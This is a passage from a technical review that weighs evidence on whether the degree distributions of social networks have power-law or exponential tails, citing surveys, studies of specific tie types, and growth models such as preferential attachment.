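Voitalov and colleagues report no p-values in their survey because they hold that regular variation cannot be tested. The definition restricts the distribution only as the degree k goes to infinity, so the distribution can take any form below any finite degree. One of their examples is uniform at low degrees and has a power-law tail that covers a fraction f of the nodes. A sample of fewer than 1/f nodes will probably contain none from the tail. A distribution that is not regularly varying can also look like a power law. This happens with a power law that has exponent 3 and an exponential cutoff at 100 contacts, because the sample must be well above 100², or 10,000, nodes before the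 cutoff shows. They also cite a growth model in which new nodes link to hubs slightly more often than in proportion to the hubs' degree. Its limit is not a power law, but it shows no visible deviation from one until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

This argument weakens the case for using a power law in a simulation. If no finite data can rule out a power law in the limit, none can establish one either, and a simulated population is finite. Voitalov and colleagues themselves say that the properties of finite networks usually depend on ℓ(k) as well as on the exponent.

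Their more practical criticism is that the fitting procedure that Broido and Clauset used tends to start the tail too low. In one test, they drew 1,000 values from a distribution whose exponent changes from 1.5 to 3 at around 500. The procedure started the tail at 2 and gave an exponent of 1.57, because it had fitted the body of the distribution instead of the tail.

Voitalov and colleagues applied their estimators to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes from KONECT, another online collection. Of the 35 undirected networks, 17 (49%) had power-law degree distributions, and 10 of those had exponents below 3 on all three estimates. Of the 49 directed networks, 24% had power-law distributions for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one of the two.

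They give no total for social networks, so the counts here come from their list of results. Of the fifteen undirected networks from online social platforms, nine are power-law, five are hardly power-law and one is not power-law. Some of these overlap, since the sites for cat and dog owners appear both separately and combined, and another site appears twice. Counting each site only once leaves seven power-law networks out of twelve. Networks from outside these platforms are less often power-law. Collaborations among film actors and two sets of scientific coauthors are hardly power-law, and email at a university is not power-law. Friendships in a survey of adolescents are not power-law either, whether one counts the friends each person named or the people who named that person. Two very large Twitter networks are power-law in both directions, with every exponent below 3.

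The classification of several social networks depends on one estimator. For the actor network, the three estimated exponents are 2.4, 3.7 and about 6,700. For the film-rating site Flixster, two estimators give about 1.9 and the third gives 54. These networks are classified as hardly power-law because one low estimate of ξ is enough for that label, but it would be just as fair to call the results inconclusive.

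### Testing the shape by shrinking the network

A third team borrowed a technique from the physics of phase transitions. In Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, the starting point is that a finite network can't have unlimited hubs, so even a true power law must bend down at the end. The question is whether the bend moves with the size of the network in the way a power law requires. In the notation used here, their hypothesis is

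F(k, N) = k^(−(γ − 1)) · f(k · N^d),

where N is the number of nodes, d is a negative number and f describes the bend. As N grows, k · N^d shrinks, so the bend moves to higher degrees and leaves a longer stretch of pure power law behind it.

Testing this requires the same network at several sizes. Serafino and colleagues deleted nodes at random to make 100 smaller versions at each of one quarter, one half and three quarters of the original size. They then plotted F(k, N) · k^(γ − 1) against k · N^d for all the sizes. If the hypothesis is true, the curves fall on top of one another. They measured the fit by S, the mean squared distance of the points from the common curve in units of their standard errors, which should be around 1 or lower. As a second check, they estimated d again using the number of links instead of the number of nodes, and the two values should agree.

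A network is strongly scale-free if S is at most 1 and the two values of d differ by no more than one standard error. It is weakly scale-free if S is at most 3 and the two values differ by no more than three standard errors, and otherwise it is not scale-free. A network is also not scale-free if its tail has fewer than ln N nodes. This minimum is small, about 10 nodes in a network of 10,000.

This method classifies BA networks as scale-free much more reliably than Broido and Clauset's grades do. It rated 98% of 1,000 simulated BA networks strongly scale-free and the rest weakly so, and it correctly rejected random graphs. It also rejected a log-normal network with σ = 0.8 (S = 5.0). But as σ increases, more log-normal networks pass, until the method hardly separates them from power laws. A pass is therefore good evidence of a broad tail but weaker evidence that the tail is a power law.

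Serafino and colleagues used the collections behind both earlier surveys but kept only one or a few networks from each family of near-copies, and they left out the Norwegian boards and the fungi. Of the remaining 185 networks, 27% were strongly scale-free, 23% weakly and 50% not. The 39 social networks, which cover friendship and communication, were scale-free much less often, with 13% strongly so, 18% weakly and 69% not. Only infrastructure networks, such as roads and flights, had a larger share that were not scale-free.

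The social category is narrower than in the other surveys because coauthorship and shared group membership have their own categories. Adding these gives 62 networks, of which 14 are strongly scale-free, 11 are weakly scale-free and 37 (60%) are not scale-free. The wider category has a larger share of scale-free networks mostly because five of the eight membership networks are strongly scale-free.

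The main limitation is that the test covers only a fourfold range of sizes, because the smallest version of each network is a quarter of the original. A random quarter of today's network is also not the same as the network when it had a quarter of its present members, so the test can't show what the network will look like as it grows.

### Ideal networks and measured ones

Much of the dispute is about whether "scale-free" describes a measured network or a process of growth. Holme describes two camps. One thinks of scale-free networks as ideal objects of infinite size, so a network is scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as it kept growing by the same mechanism, even if it fails a statistical test today. The other camp applies the term to the finite networks that people have measured. Holme suggests keeping both ideas and calling the first "emergent" and the second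 "statistical".

The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on which sense of "scale-free" is meant, but the two claims aren't equally useful. To show that a network is scale-free in the emergent sense, researchers have to work out how it grows and extrapolate to infinite size. Holme points out that this is strictly impossible where nobody recorded the growth. Simulations of cooperation also run on a fixed number of agents, often a few thousand or fewer, so the degrees actually present determine the payoffs. Modelers who justify a scale-free network by saying that real social networks resemble it are making the statistical claim.

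Holme believed that by 2018 most network scientists had stopped worrying about exact power laws and cared more about whether the degree distribution had a heavy tail. New definitions of "scale-free" have still continued to appear. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) proposes judging networks by a quantity other than the degree distribution. Some recent work with large collections of networks addresses different questions. For example, *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) examines how properties such as degree assortativity change with network size.

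### Where the results on social networks agree

None of the three surveys supports the claim that social networks in general have power-law tails. But they don't show that the tails are exponential either. Broido and Clauset pool networks from all domains when they compare power-law and exponential fits, so their result isn't specific to social networks. The index that Voitalov and colleagues estimate is zero for both exponential and log-normal tails, and a network with either kind of tail can fail Serafino and colleagues' test. A log-normal tail, which is broad but lacks a power law's largest hubs, is compatible with all three surveys' results.

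The surveys also agree that the exponent is often too high to produce extreme hubs. Many of the scientific collaboration networks in Broido and Clauset's collection have plausible power-law tails, but none reaches the Strong grade. Voitalov and colleagues' six exponent estimates for their two scientific collaboration networks are all above 3, and five are above 4.

The type of tie appears to matter more than whether a network is classed as social. Most of the convincing power laws come from large platforms where making a link takes one click, above all Twitter, although the college Facebook networks show that being online isn't enough. Ties that take time to maintain, such as friendship and joint research, seldom pass the stricter tests. With 10,000 nodes, a mean degree of 4 and an exponent of 4, the largest hub would have about 57 contacts, compared with 200 in the BA-like network. For Twitter,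 where the estimated exponents are between 1.9 and 2.4, the BA model instead makes the hubs too small.

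## How are contacts distributed in particular kinds of social tie?

In data on single kinds of tie, the tail of the degree distribution ranges from thinner than an exponential to heavier than the BA model's. This section covers the ties roughly in order from closest to loosest.

### School friends and acquaintances

*Classes of behavior of small-world networks* (Amaral, Scala and colleagues, 2000) compared seven networks and sorted them into scale-free, broad-scale and single-scale classes. The degree distribution of a broad-scale network follows a power law over some range and then falls off sharply. A single-scale network has a tail that falls fast throughout, either exponentially or like a Gaussian (the bell curve). A Gaussian tail is even thinner than an exponential one, because the logarithm of the share of nodes falls with the square of the distance from the mean.

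Amaral and colleagues judged the degree distributions of two social networks to be Gaussian, based on plots and fitted curves. In one network, 43 Mormons in Utah reported how many other Mormons they knew. In the other, 417 students at a junior high school named their two or three best friends, and a student's degree was the number of schoolmates who chose them.

Neither data set provides much information about the tail. A random sample of 43 people has only about a 35% chance of including anyone from the best-connected 1% of a population. Among the students, the three-name limit hides popularity. Under that limit, the person with 60 friends in the earlier questionnaire example would be named only about nine times. If 417 students each named three others at random, the most-chosen student would also be named about nine times, so a real hub could not be distinguished from a student named often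 by chance in a school without hubs.

The acquaintance data are more informative about the middle of the distribution. A bell shape means most people have a moderate number of acquaintances, whereas in a BA network the lowest degree is the most common. A sample of 43 people is too small to rule out a power-law tail, but Voitalov and colleagues found none in the larger survey of adolescent friendships they analyzed.

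Wearable sensors that log who stands close to whom avoid two problems with surveys: people forget contacts, and some questionnaires limit how many they can name. But a sensor study typically covers one school, office or conference for a few days, and nobody can meet more people than are present. Even a perfect record of such a setting is weak evidence about the tail of the contact distribution in a whole population.

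### Phone calls

In *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks* (2007), Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues built a network from 18 weeks of mobile calls among about a fifth of one country's population. They linked two users only if each had called the other, which removed most calls between strangers. The network had 4.6 million users and 7.0 million links, with a mean degree of about 3.

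The curve they fitted is a shifted power law,

p(k) = C · (k + 10.9)^(−8.4).

Barabási proposed this form for real networks. Its tail is a power law, but the exponent is so high that the curve behaves much like an exponential over the range where most users are. At any degree k, it falls as fast as an exponential with a scale of (k + 10.9)/8.4, which is 1.4 at one contact, 2.5 at ten and 4.9 at thirty. A true exponential would keep the same scale throughout, while the scale of an unshifted power law with an exponent of 3 would rise from 0.3 to 10 over the same range.

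By the same rough estimate as before, a network of 4.6 million people with a mean degree of 3 would have a largest degree of about 32 if its degree distribution had an exponential tail starting at one contact. The largest degree would be about 84 under the fitted curve and about 3,200 under a power law with an exponent of 3. Onnela and colleagues concluded that the network has few hubs and therefore lacks many of the usual properties of scale-free networks.

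They contrasted this with an exponent of 2.1 for incoming calls on landlines. They argued that the two differ because most large landline hubs are institutions' numbers, which their mobile data lacked. The heavy tail in the landline data may therefore come mostly from switchboards.

The mobile data omit four-fifths of the population and every contact who never called back, so the true degrees are higher. The missing people can't easily explain the steep tail, though, because leaving people out at random doesn't change a power law's exponent.

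### Sexual partners

Among close ties, sexual contact has the strongest evidence for a power law, and also the most disputed. *The Web of Human Sexual Contacts* (Liljeros, Edling and colleagues, 2001) used a 1996 survey in which 2,810 Swedes, 59% of those approached, reported their numbers of partners. The survey didn't record who was linked to whom, but a random sample of people who report all their partners is enough to estimate a degree distribution.

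Liljeros and colleagues plotted the cumulative distribution of the number of sexual partners people had in the past year. On log-log axes, it looked straight above four partners for women and above five for men, with slopes that correspond to exponents γ of about 3.5 and 3.3. They concluded that the network is scale-free and that safe-sex campaigns should focus on the people with the most partners.

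Jones and Handcock (2003), in *An Assessment of Preferential Attachment as a Mechanism for Human Sexual Network Formation*, objected to the method. Neighboring points on a cumulative plot are highly correlated, typically at 0.7 or more, so a straight run of points may be an accident. They instead used maximum likelihood to fit the Yule distribution, which preferential attachment produces in the long run:

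p(k) = (γ − 1) · Γ(k) Γ(γ) / Γ(k + γ).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When γ = 3, the formula becomes 4/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], given earlier for the simplest preferential-attachment model. Jones and Handcock fitted the general formula to the number of partners people had in the past year in three countries. For every group except Ugandan women, they fitted the shares of people with no partner or one partner separately.

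| Survey | Women | Exponent (95% interval) | Men | Exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakai district, Uganda | 803 | 17.04 (12.58–25.19) | 621 | 5.43 (4.32–6.53) |
| Sweden | 1,335 | 4.23 (3.60–5.21) | 1,476 | 3.25 (3.01–3.63) |
| United States | 1,919 | 3.84 (3.34–4.55) | 1,506 | 3.03 (2.80–3.32) |

The exponent of 17 for Ugandan women is so high that the distribution lacks the heavy tail usually associated with a power law. It implies that about 18 women had one partner for every woman who had two. Only the interval for American men includes exponents of 3 or less, at which the variance is infinite. Even for them, Jones and Handcock found that a distribution without a power-law tail fit better.

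In their reply, *Distributions of number of sexual partnerships have power law decaying tails and finite variance*, Liljeros, Edling and colleagues argued that the two sets of estimates agree, because the original paper reported cumulative slopes, which are 1 lower than the exponents Jones and Handcock estimated. This is correct, but the reply also shows how much the exponent depends on the method. For Swedish men with at least one partner, fitting a power law gave 2.73 and fitting a Yule distribution gave 4.13. Earlier analyses of the same survey answers gave 3.25 and 3.31, so the estimates fall on both sides of 3.

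Liljeros and colleagues also pointed out that their critics had ignored the lifetime totals, which cover a wider range. Above 20 partners, the maximum likelihood estimate of the exponent was 2.37 for men and about 3.1 for women. Lifetime totals are better for judging the shape of the tail, but they include partners from different decades, whereas an agent's degree in most simulations of cooperation is the number of contacts it has at one time.

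Later surveys haven't settled the matter. Hamilton, Handcock and Morris, in *Degree Distributions in Sexual Networks*, compared several models on five American surveys and found that none was consistently the best. In a survey of 3,588 men who have sex with men in Beijing, described in *Expanded antiretroviral treatment, sexual networks, and condom use*, the tail above ten partners had an exponent of about 2.2 for partners over three months and 1.8 for partners over a lifetime. But the researchers started the tail where the plot looked straight, a practice Jones and Handcock had criticized.

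*Is the network of heterosexual contact in Japan scale free?* (Ito, Tamura and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct test against an exponential. The study asked 2,500 men and 2,500 women online how many sexual partners they had had in their lifetime and in the past three months. A power law fit the answers better than the geometric distribution, the exponential's whole-number version, for both sexes and both periods, with exponents between 2 and 3. It also fit better than the negative binomial, a skewed distribution with an essentially exponential tail that had fit some of the earlier surveys better than a power law.

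A power law with a cutoff at about 900 fit men's lifetime partner counts even better on a likelihood test. Two criteria that penalize extra parameters gave conflicting results on whether the improvement justified adding the cutoff. The questionnaire accepted no answer above 999, which may have contributed to the cutoff.

The respondents came from a market-research panel, and many gave round numbers such as 10, 50 or 100. One woman entered 999 for both periods. Removing outliers changed the exponents but not the ranking of the distributions, and a second survey that offered ranges instead of a number box also favored the power law. The heavy tail is therefore hard to dismiss as an effect of the survey form, although exaggerated answers would also produce one.

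### Co-authors and film casts

The third social network in the comparison by Amaral and colleagues linked actors who had appeared in the same film. The number of collaborators per actor followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.3, but only between about 30 and 300 collaborators. Beyond that, the distribution seemed to fall even faster than an exponential, which they attributed to actors retiring. Extending the power law past 300 in a simulation would therefore create hubs that don't exist in the film industry.

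A much larger study reached a different description. Williams and Chen (2025), in *Weibull Processes in Network Degree Distributions*, analyzed 272 million academic authors from 1800 to 2020 and 1.88 million film actors from 1900 to 2020. They compared a power law and a log-normal with the Weibull distribution, whose cumulative form is

F(k) = e^(−(k/λ)^s).

The scale λ (lambda) stretches the curve, and the shape s sets how thick the tail is. With s = 1, the Weibull is exactly an exponential. Its tail is thicker than an exponential's when s is below 1 and thinner when s is above 1.

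In both networks, the Weibull distribution fit best once the network had matured. The shape parameter was between 0.9 and 1.1 for actors and between 0.8 and 1.0 for authors, where it stayed as the academic network grew from about ten thousand people to over a hundred million. With 10,000 nodes and a scale of 2, shapes of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 give largest degrees of about 32, 18 and 15, all far below the 200 of the BA-like network in the earlier example.

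Some social ties have a Weibull shape far below 1. *Different time scales used for sexual partner surveys pose a challenge* fitted a Weibull to the partner counts of British men who have sex with men and found a shape of 0.16 over four weeks and 0.10 over a year. With a shape this low, the Weibull is close to a power law.

The collaboration result has several weaknesses, although it looks like the best case for calling a social network exponential. Williams and Chen scored the fits by chi-square, a weighted sum of squared gaps between the curve and the binned data. They had fitted the Weibull and log-normal by least squares, which minimizes a similar sum, but the power law by maximum likelihood, which does not. This put the power law at a disadvantage.

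They also report that the academic network's tail stays within 10% of a power law above about nine co-authors. No exponential could stay that close to a power law over a wide range of degrees. The Weibull's advantage therefore probably comes from the low degrees, where the measured distribution is flatter than a power law. Its shape parameter near 1 describes typical authors better than the most connected ones.

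The definition of a link also affects the degree distribution. Williams and Chen added a link two years before a paper or film came out and removed it on release, so a degree counts only current collaborators. Amaral and colleagues counted everyone an actor had ever worked with, which may be why they saw a long power-law stretch. As with sexual partners, counting contacts over a career or a lifetime allows a wider spread. Large teams can also thicken the tail. A paper with 1,000 authors gives each of them 999 links at once, although few of those pairs will have worked together in a way that a two-player game could represent.

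### Mutual friends online

Facebook friendship requires both people's consent but little upkeep. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) studied the complete network of 721 million active users and 68.7 billion friendships rather than a sample. The mean number of friends was about 190 and the median was 99. The distribution was clearly curved on log-log axes, and they judged a strict power law inappropriate. They did not test which other formula fits best.

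The published figures also rule out a plain exponential. An exponential with a minimum of 1 and a mean of 190 has a median of about 132. The real median is lower, so the real distribution is more skewed. With 721 million people, an exponential would give a largest degree of about 3,900, but enough users had reached Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends to produce a visible cutoff there.

A plain log-normal fails for users with few friends. With the same mean and median, it would peak at about 27 friends, but the measured share of users falls almost steadily from one friend upwards. The only exception is a small kink near 20, which Ugander and colleagues attribute to Facebook's efforts to get new users to 20 friends.

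*A Walk in Facebook* (2009) used an earlier sample and described the same curve as two straight pieces, with an exponent of 1.32 below 300 friends and 3.38 from 300 up to the limit. The curve is therefore much steeper in the tail.

Sala, Gaito and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting Degree Distribution Models for Social Graph Analysis*, compared seven formulas for the degree distribution on seven Facebook graphs, most of them for a single region, and on Orkut, another friendship site. The graphs ranged from about 14,000 to 3 million users. In the London graph, which had 1.6 million users, the power law overestimated the number of the best-connected people by up to five orders of magnitude, and the exponential underestimated the number of people with 2,000 friends by four.

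Across the whole range of degrees, the exponential fit all eight graphs better than the power law did, and seven of them better than the log-normal did. The Pareto-lognormal, which follows a power of the degree k when k is low and has a log-normal tail, was the best compromise between accuracy and simplicity. A power law with an exponential cutoff still had too few hubs.

The power law's error is large partly because Sala and colleagues fitted each formula to all users, so a single exponent had to cover both the shallow and steep parts of the curve. A power law that began at 300 friends, with the exponent of 3.38 from *A Walk in Facebook*, would exaggerate the hubs much less. But a BA network follows roughly one power law from its lowest degree upwards, so the comparison is fair for the networks that cooperation studies usually use.

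Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, fitted only the tail of each network's degree distribution, using the procedure of Clauset and colleagues. They rejected the power law for Facebook, Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal. Their data covered 117 million Friendster users and over 95% of the community on LiveJournal, a blogging site. Since LiveJournal users can befriend someone who doesn't befriend them back, Garcia and colleagues kept only mutual links there.

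With so many users, even a small misfit leads to rejection of the power law. The LiveJournal tail began at 88 friends and held 81,141 people, and its KS distance from the fitted power law was only 0.02. A misfit this small might not affect a simulation. Garcia and colleagues didn't fit any other distribution, so their rejections aren't evidence for an exponential. They report p-values of less than 10^(−15), which is more precise than their described method allows, because they generated only 100 synthetic data sets per network.

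A statistical test did not reject a power law for Myspace (p = 0.22). But the fit included only users with at least 2,350 friends, 623 of the 100,000 (0.6%), and covered roughly a tenfold range of degrees. The data also came from a crawl that followed links, which can create an artificial power-law tail.

### One-way following

A second LiveJournal crawl gave the opposite result. For *Inference of the Russian Drug Community*, Dijkstra, Yakushev and colleagues (2013) collected 98,602 randomly selected Russian profiles and counted both the people each user followed and the user's followers. The power law they fitted to degrees of 8 and above had an exponent of 1.54, and the goodness-of-fit test didn't reject it (p = 0.57).

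The power-law fit is doubtful, so the difference may not be due to the looser tie or the smaller sample. A power law with this exponent and starting point would give about a tenth of the people in the tail more than 524 contacts, the largest degree in the data. A gap of that size could pass the test only if the tail contained a few dozen people, but with a mean degree of about 20, it must have contained thousands. Dijkstra and colleagues also tested no other distribution, so their result is weak evidence for a power law on LiveJournal.

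Other one-way networks provide better evidence. *On the Topology of the Facebook Page Network* (2013) studied 4.8 million Facebook pages and about 24 million links between them, and reported power laws with exponents between 2 and 3 for likes. The nodes are pages, though, not people. The strongest case remains the Twitter data that Voitalov and colleagues analyzed.

Following someone also differs from being linked to them in a simulated game. A person with a million followers can ignore them all, but in the game both linked players have to act.

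### When "exponential" is the right word

Few of these studies tested an exponential directly, and those that did seldom found that it was the best description of the whole distribution.

| Tie | Best-supported description | How an exponential compares |
|---|---|---|
| School friendship and acquaintance | Gaussian, from small or limited data | Tail too thick |
| Mobile calls | Shifted power law, exponent 8.4 | Close for most users, but hubs too small |
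| Sexual partners | Disputed; power law in Japan, no consistent winner in the United States | Loses to the power law in Japan |
| Current co-authors and film colleagues | Weibull, shape 0.8–1.1 | Nearly the same for typical people, doubtful in the tail |
| Film colleagues over a career | Power law from 30 to 300, then a cutoff | Misses the power-law stretch |
| Mutual friends on Facebook and Orkut | Pareto-lognormal | Better than a power law overall, but too few hubs |
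| Followers on Twitter | Power law, exponent about 2 | Tail far too thin |

Among social networks, "exponential" strictly fits only those of current collaborations, and even there with reservations. Amaral and colleagues found clearly exponential tails in a power grid, the world's airports and the nervous system of a worm, but not in any of their social networks. They put exponential and Gaussian tails in the same class, so it is easy to call a social network exponential when the evidence shows only that its degrees have a typical scale.

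"Exponential" is more defensible as a loose term for a tail without enormous hubs. In that sense it covers school friends, acquaintances, phone contacts and current collaborators. Mutual friendship online is an intermediate case, more accurately described as having a log-normal tail. For a simulation, the size of the error matters more than the name. In the phone network, an exponential underestimates the size of the largest hub by a factor of about 2.6, while a power law with the BA model's exponent overestimates it by a factor of about 38.

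## What processes produce power-law or exponential tails in social ties?

Most simulations of cooperation grow their networks by a rule instead of copying a measured network. A modeler who chooses a BA network therefore assumes that newcomers prefer people who already have many contacts. If newcomers choose at random instead, and nothing else changes, the tail of the degree distribution becomes exponential.

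### Two attachment rules

In *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, Barabási, Albert and Jeong derived both the power-law and the exponential tail with the same mean-field approximation, which ignores chance and assumes that every node gains links at its average rate. One node arrives per time step and brings m links, so at time t there are about t nodes and mt links, and the degrees add up to about 2mt.

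With preferential attachment, a node of degree k receives each new link with probability k/(2mt). Since m links arrive per step, its degree grows at the rate

dk/dt = m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t).

A node that joined at time s with m links therefore has k = m√(t/s) links at time t. The nodes with degree k or more are those that joined before s = t × m²/k². Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so these make up a share F(k) = m²/k² of the network, and the degree distribution is

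p(k) = 2m²/k³.

With uniform attachment, every node has the same chance, 1/t, of receiving each new link. Then dk/dt = m/t, which gives k = m[1 + ln(t/s)]. The nodes with degree k or more joined before s = t × e^(1 − k/m), so

F(k) = e^(−(k − m)/m) and p(k) = (1/m) × e^(−(k − m)/m).

This is an exponential tail with scale κ = m.

Setting m = 2 gives the two example networks from the start of the report, with F(k) = (k/2)^(−2) for preferential attachment and F(k) = e^(−(k − 2)/2) for uniform attachment. The growth curves also give each network's largest degree, which belongs to the first node. With 10,000 nodes, it is 2√10,000 = 200 under preferential attachment and 2(1 + ln 10,000), or about 20, under uniform attachment. The oldest nodes are the hubs in both networks, but age is a much bigger advantage under preferential attachment.

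The approximation gives the correct shapes for the distributions but not the exact numbers. With m = 1, it gives 2/k³ for preferential attachment, while the exact distribution approaches 4/k³. With m = 2, the largest degree in the exact calculations is about 245 instead of 200 under preferential attachment, and about 25 instead of 20 under uniform attachment, so it is still about ten times larger under preferential attachment.

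For other networks the approximation can fail badly, because it treats all nodes of the same age as having their average degree. *A critique of the Mean Field Approximation in preferential attachment networks* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the oldest of t nodes is equally likely to have any degree from 1 to t, the next oldest any degree from 1 to t − 1, and so on. With 100 nodes, the approximation predicts that every degree up to 51 is equally common, each accounting for 2% of nodes. The true share falls from about 5% of nodes at degree 1 to 0.7% at degree 50.

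### Populations that don't grow

Preferential attachment produces a lasting power law only if the network keeps growing. Barabási and colleagues simulated a fixed set of nodes in which, at each step, a randomly chosen node linked to another with probability proportional to the other node's degree. The degree distribution looked like a power law early on but turned into a bell curve as links accumulated. *Preferential attachment alone is not sufficient to generate scale free random networks* (2012) derives an exponential tail for a different fixed-population model in which links are also more likely to go to well-connected nodes.

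Many social settings, such as schools and workplaces, stay roughly constant in size because people leave as others arrive. *Exact solutions for models of evolving networks with addition and deletion* analyzes constant-size networks with uniform attachment and finds a degree distribution whose tail falls faster than any exponential. With a mean degree of 10, the variance of the degrees is about 6.7. The mean-field formula gives a variance of 25 for a growing network with uniform attachment and the same mean. Turnover could therefore explain why the school and acquaintance data looked bell-shaped, although those data were too limited to show much about the tail.

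### Aging and the cost of links

Hubs may be unable to keep gaining links even as a network grows. Amaral and colleagues simulated the BA model with two added constraints. In one version, nodes aged and eventually stopped receiving links, as actors do when they retire. In the other, links had a cost or nodes had a limited capacity, like an airport that can handle only so many landings per hour. Both constraints cut off the power law at high degrees, and strengthening them shrank the power-law range until it disappeared.

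Both obstacles affect hubs most, since hubs are the oldest nodes and have the most links. In the BA-like example network, only about 100 of the 10,000 nodes (1%) have 20 or more contacts. A limit of 20 would constrain only those nodes, but it would restrict the power law to the range from 2 to 20 contacts.

### Gaining and losing ties

The BA model also assumes that links last forever. In *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013) used 19 months of mobile calls among about 20 million people to test how long ties last. They studied a seven-month window and used the six months on either side to judge which ties were new and which had ended. They kept only calls within one operator's network and ties in which each person had called the other.

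On average, people gained about eight ties during the window and lost about eight. Gains and losses also nearly balanced for most individuals, so their number of active ties stayed almost constant. The number of new ties was typically about 0.75 times the number of active ties. This resembles preferential attachment, because well-connected people gained more ties, but they also lost more, so their advantage didn't build up over time as it does in the BA model.

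Measured degree therefore depends on the length of the observation period. Someone with 20 active ties at any one time would typically have had about 35 different contacts over the seven months. A network built from the whole period would make all 35 of them that person's partners in every round of a simulated game.

People differ in how many ties they can maintain, and the tail of the degree distribution depends on how unequal these capacities are. A stable number of ties per person therefore doesn't by itself make the tail thin.

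### Dunbar's number

The best-known estimate of a limit on active ties is Dunbar's number, about 150. In 1992 Robin Dunbar related the size of primates' social groups to the relative size of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and extrapolated the relationship to humans. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* compares personal networks measured using data such as Christmas card lists, phone calls and Facebook friends. Their mean sizes range from 78 to 250 and average about 154.

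Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Validation of Dunbar's number in Twitter conversations*, looked for the limit in replies among 1.7 million users. The average number of replies a user sent to each contact rose with the number of contacts, peaked at between 100 and 200 contacts, and then fell. The number of contacts with whom users exchanged replies leveled off at between 200 and 300.

The brain-size argument is much weaker than these measurements. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the extrapolation with newer data and methods that account for how closely species are related. One method gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from about 4 to 520. The other gave 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. These ranges are too wide for brain data to support any particular number. Measurements of personal networks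 also disagree, and one earlier estimate was 291.

*Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (Li, Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 906 people about how they divided their energy among their closest 5, 15 and 150 relationships. The answers varied widely. The survey couldn't test whether Dunbar's limit exists, because the researchers explained Dunbar's number to the respondents first and chose the group sizes themselves.

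Even if reliable, the figure of 150 is an average, so it doesn't determine the shape of the tail. But it does make the BA model's largest hubs implausible for ties that take time to maintain. The hub in the example network has 50 times the mean degree. If the mean were 150 active ties, the hub would have 7,500. If the mean of 4 instead counted only close friends, the hub would have 200 close friends, more than Dunbar's figure for all of a person's stable relationships.

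The Twitter results suggest a limit on the effort people can spend on their contacts rather than on the number of contacts they can list. Gonçalves and colleagues reproduced the peak in a model where each user could handle only a limited queue of messages. The model's network had a power-law exponent of 2.4, so a power law can coexist with limited attention if hubs neglect most of their contacts.

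### Strangers and friends of friends

Jackson and Rogers (2007), in *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends*, showed that preferential attachment can arise without newcomers knowing who is popular. In their model, each newcomer meets some people at random and then meets some of those people's contacts. The second step favors people with many contacts because they are easier to reach through a friend.

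Direct evidence supports this second step, at least online. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) found in *The invisible handshake* that sharing a contact in itself makes two social media users more likely to connect.

The mathematics appears in an earlier working paper, *Search in the Formation of Large Networks* (2004). Each newcomer makes m links on average, and the mixing parameter r is the number made through random meetings divided by the number made through friends of friends. If d is the number of links a node has received, then

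dd/dt = (rm + d)/[(1 + r)t].

The term rm comes from random meetings, and the term d comes from friends of friends. For nodes that start with no received links, the share with d or more is

F(d) = [rm/(d + rm)]^(1 + r).

This is a shifted power law with exponent γ = r + 2. As r goes to infinity, it approaches e^(−d/m), the exponential that uniform attachment produces. The BA model's distribution is the case r = 1. A node's total degree is k = d + m, since it made m links itself, and when r = 1 the growth equation becomes dk/dt = k/(2t), the same as in the BA model. An equal mix of strangers and friends of friends therefore gives the same degree distribution as preferential attachment, and a larger share of strangers makes the hubs smaller.

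Jackson and Rogers estimated r for six networks, two of them made up of documents rather than people. They took m from the mean number of links and chose the r that best fitted the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes. In the working paper, the fits had R² values of 0.94 to 0.99, but Clauset and colleagues showed that a high R² on such a plot is weak evidence. The estimates of r also changed before publication, from 3.5 to 4.7 for co-authors and from 0.5 to 0.57 for web pages.

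Nearly all friendships among 67 prison inmates and romances among 572 high school students appeared to come from random meetings. Random meetings also appeared to produce a large share of co-authorships among economists. König (2016), in *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability*, reached a compatible result with a later model. Local search mattered in every network he studied, but economists searched more broadly for co-authors.

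### Retesting the six networks

In *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics*, Michael Leung used the same six data sets to compare a power law with an exponential. His test calculates the difference between the two distributions' log-likelihoods at each node, then multiplies the differences for randomly drawn pairs of nodes. If the distributions fit equally well, the products average about zero. Otherwise they are positive on average, and the sign of the log-likelihood ratio for the full data shows which distribution fits better. Limiting the number of pairs keeps the effect of dependence between nodes small compared with the randomness of the draws, but also makes real differences harder to detect.

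In the table, the largest degree is the mean-field value for a network of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4 and the published r. The likelihood ratios are normalized, like the z in the earlier worked example, and positive values favor the power law.

| Network | Published r | Largest degree | Likelihood ratio | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics co-authors | 4.7 | about 40 | −36.45 | Exponential |
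| Prison friendships | Infinite | about 20 | −6.13 | Exponential |
| High school romances | Infinite | about 20 | −13.75 | Exponential |
| Ham radio calls | 5 | about 38 | −1.75 | Undecided |
| Citations between papers | 0.63 | about 360 | −3.84 | Exponential or undecided |
| Links between web pages | 0.57 | about 400 | +62.46 | Power law |

The new test did not favor the power law for any of the networks of people. Its results for co-authors, prison friendships, romances and web pages were the same for every number of pairs that Leung tried. For the radio network, which had only 41 operators, it was always inconclusive, although the conventional test, which treats nodes as independent, had favored the exponential. For citations, the new test favored the exponential at three settings and was inconclusive at two, including the recommended one.

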